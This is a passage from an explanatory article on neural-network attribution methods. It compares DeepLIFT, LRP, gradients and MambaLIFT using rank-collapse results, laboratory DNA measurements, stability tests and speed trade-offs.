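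DeepLIFT was the only one of these modified methods whose maps depended properly on the later layers. The others included guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, and some of their maps barely changed even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, and the failing methods produced almost identical maps for both. In one picture of a cat and a dog, a common version of LRP gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

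The cause is easiest to see in the LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the list of scores by a matrix, and under this rule no entry in the matrix is negative. Each layer then mixes the scores by a kind of averaging. Suppose a network has two units per layer, and every layer keeps 0.7 of a unit's score in place and passes 0.3 to the other unit:

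| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

After five layers, the starting class hardly matters. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list, so the last layer, which decides the class, can change only the overall strength or sign of the map.

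Negative entries can prevent this. If one of the two 0.3s in the example becomes −0.3, the lists for the two classes stay at right angles however many layers they pass through. DeepLIFT keeps the signs of the weights. When it tracks positive and negative scores separately, a negative weight turns a negative score from the layer above into a positive one below, so the two kinds keep mixing. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing as a test, DeepLIFT collapsed as quickly as the worst of the other methods, which is strong evidence that the mixing protects it. Having some negative entries isn't always enough, though, since LRP's αβ-rule still collapsed with its usual settings of 2 and 1.

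These results don't show that DeepLIFT follows the model better than plain gradients. The gradient also keeps the signs of the weights, so it doesn't collapse, and neither do gradient×input, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. Failing the check can rule a method out, but passing it is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, reversing the sign of every DeepLIFT score would leave the maps just as dependent on the later layers.

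The result for DeepLIFT doesn't automatically cover MambaLIFT either. At a very high setting of the borrowed convolution rule, each unit would pass back only non-negative shares, which leads to collapse. Kakati and Puhan use a low setting of 0.15, but the rule still pushes toward non-negative shares, and it was the rule that helped most in their pixel test.

Erasing pixels may not reveal whether a method ignores the network's later layers. Sixt and colleagues cite a version of the erasure test that retrains the network on the erased images so that it adapts to the missing pixels. In that test, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than random scores, although only guided backpropagation ignores the later layers. The failure is also hard to see in standard image collections, because most of their pictures show one kind of object, and a map that marks the object looks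 right whatever class it is supposed to explain.

### Comparing scores with laboratory measurements

In biology, researchers can sometimes compare the scores with an experiment. Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019), in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, trained a network, MPRA-DragoNN, on about 487,000 fragments of human DNA, each 145 letters long. In an earlier experiment, researchers had placed each fragment next to a gene in living cells and measured how active the gene became. The fragments overlapped, each starting five letters after the last, so the researchers could also estimate from the measurements how much each letter contributed.

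Movva and colleagues averaged these laboratory scores and the DeepLIFT scores over each of about 328,000 places where the DNA matched a known motif. The two had a correlation of 0.43, which rose to 0.86 when they averaged over all the matches to each motif, about 170 per motif. They also used each method to identify matches that scored significantly higher than shuffled ones. Of the 51,730 matches identified by at least one method, 10,556 were identified by both, about four times as many as expected by chance.

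As biologists already knew to expect, motifs for HNF4, a protein important in the liver, scored highly in liver cells but not in blood cells, while motifs for GATA1 scored highly in blood cells but not in liver cells. Around one strongly activating motif, the DeepLIFT scores were concentrated on its six core letters, while the laboratory scores were raised over about 200 letters.

The correlations are harder to interpret than they look:

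- Movva and colleagues trained the network on the same measurements that produced the laboratory scores, so the two aren't independent.
- The measurements are noisy. Two repeats of the experiment had an average correlation of only 0.40.
- The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the measurements at best. If the network is wrong about a motif, a faithful explanation of the network should disagree with the laboratory.
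- They didn't calculate gradient×input for comparison, so the 0.43 can't show that DeepLIFT did better than a gradient.

The 0.86 is therefore good evidence that DeepLIFT can identify which motifs matter on average in a network trained on such data, but much weaker evidence about any single score.

To estimate the effect of a single mutation, Movva and colleagues ran the network on the original and mutated sequences and took the difference between the outputs. They did this instead of using DeepLIFT because they wanted the effect of one specific change. The method predicted the right direction of the effect for 32 of 40 mutations measured in a separate experiment.

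### Do the scores stay stable?

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, ask whether scores stay about the same when nothing important has changed. They set four conditions:

- A little noise in the input should change the scores only a little.
- If two inputs carry the same information, merging them should leave the explanation the same.
- An update that barely changes the model's predictions should barely change the scores.
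- The scores should change gradually as the data shift or as time passes.

They measure how far the scores drift in each case and calculate reliability as 1/(1 + drift), so 1 means perfectly stable. They group DeepLIFT with integrated gradients and DeepSHAP as methods that are useful but have clear failures when inputs are duplicated, over time or after model updates.

The clearest failure is on duplicated inputs. When Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one sensor reading in movement data, DeepLIFT gave 0.38 to the original and 0.36 to the copy. Their measure deletes the copy's score and compares the remaining scores with the explanation for the merged input, so any method that splits credit between the two will fail. But DeepLIFT is meant to split credit, and if the network uses both copies equally, giving each half the credit describes the network accurately. This test matters more to someone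 who wants to know how important the underlying quantity is, and that person can add the two scores.

DeepLIFT's drift over time was 0.03 on recordings of brain activity and 0.01 on movement data, but 0.95 on Norwegian electricity demand. Integrated gradients also drifted by 0.95 on the electricity data, so the cause is probably not specific to DeepLIFT.

The evidence on noise is conflicting. The main results list a drift of nearly 1 for DeepLIFT on all three datasets, which means a reliability of about 0.5, but in a test on a small simulated system its reliability was 0.98. The results for model updates are also hard to use because they include a negative drift for DeepSHAP, and drift is a distance, which can't be negative. DeepLIFT can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function, which is a separate reason to expect some instability after updates.

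The stability of scores doesn't show how accurate they are. On the brain recordings, random scores drifted less over time than DeepLIFT's, and Sengupta and colleagues note that an explanation that never changes would have perfect reliability while explaining nothing. On a synthetic test, gradient×input had a reliability over time of only 0.21, yet a simple model built on its top-ranked inputs predicted well (R² of 0.87). They didn't run DeepLIFT on that test, so the study doesn't establish whether DeepLIFT or gradient×input is more stable.

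### When a plain gradient is the better choice

A gradient is the right tool for finding how to change an input to get a different output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of adversarial attacks, where someone looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier fail. DeepLIFT's multipliers can mislead here. In the levelled-off network, they would suggest that slightly lowering either input lowers the output, when in fact the output would stay the same.

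Gradient×input is also enough when the network is close to linear over the relevant range. A user can check this with little computation by adding up the gradient×input scores and comparing the total with the change in output between an all-zero input and the actual input. A large gap means the gradient changes between the two, but a small gap is less conclusive because errors in individual scores can cancel.

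Neither method is needed to find the effect of changing one known input, because running the network twice gives the exact answer. Gradients can still help find candidates when there are too many inputs or hidden units to test one by one, as in attribution patching.

Speed matters most for large jobs. At the speeds Kakati and Puhan measured on the smaller VMamba model, 1,000 images take 27 seconds with gradient×input and about 53 minutes with MambaLIFT and four references. But gradient×input's scores were almost useless on that model, so the time saved matters little. MambaLRP took only about twice as long as gradient×input and came close to MambaLIFT in the pixel tests, which makes it the better trade-off for someone who only needs to rank pixels. On an ordinary ReLU network, the Rescale rule with one reference is fast enough that speed is hardly a reason to prefer the gradient.
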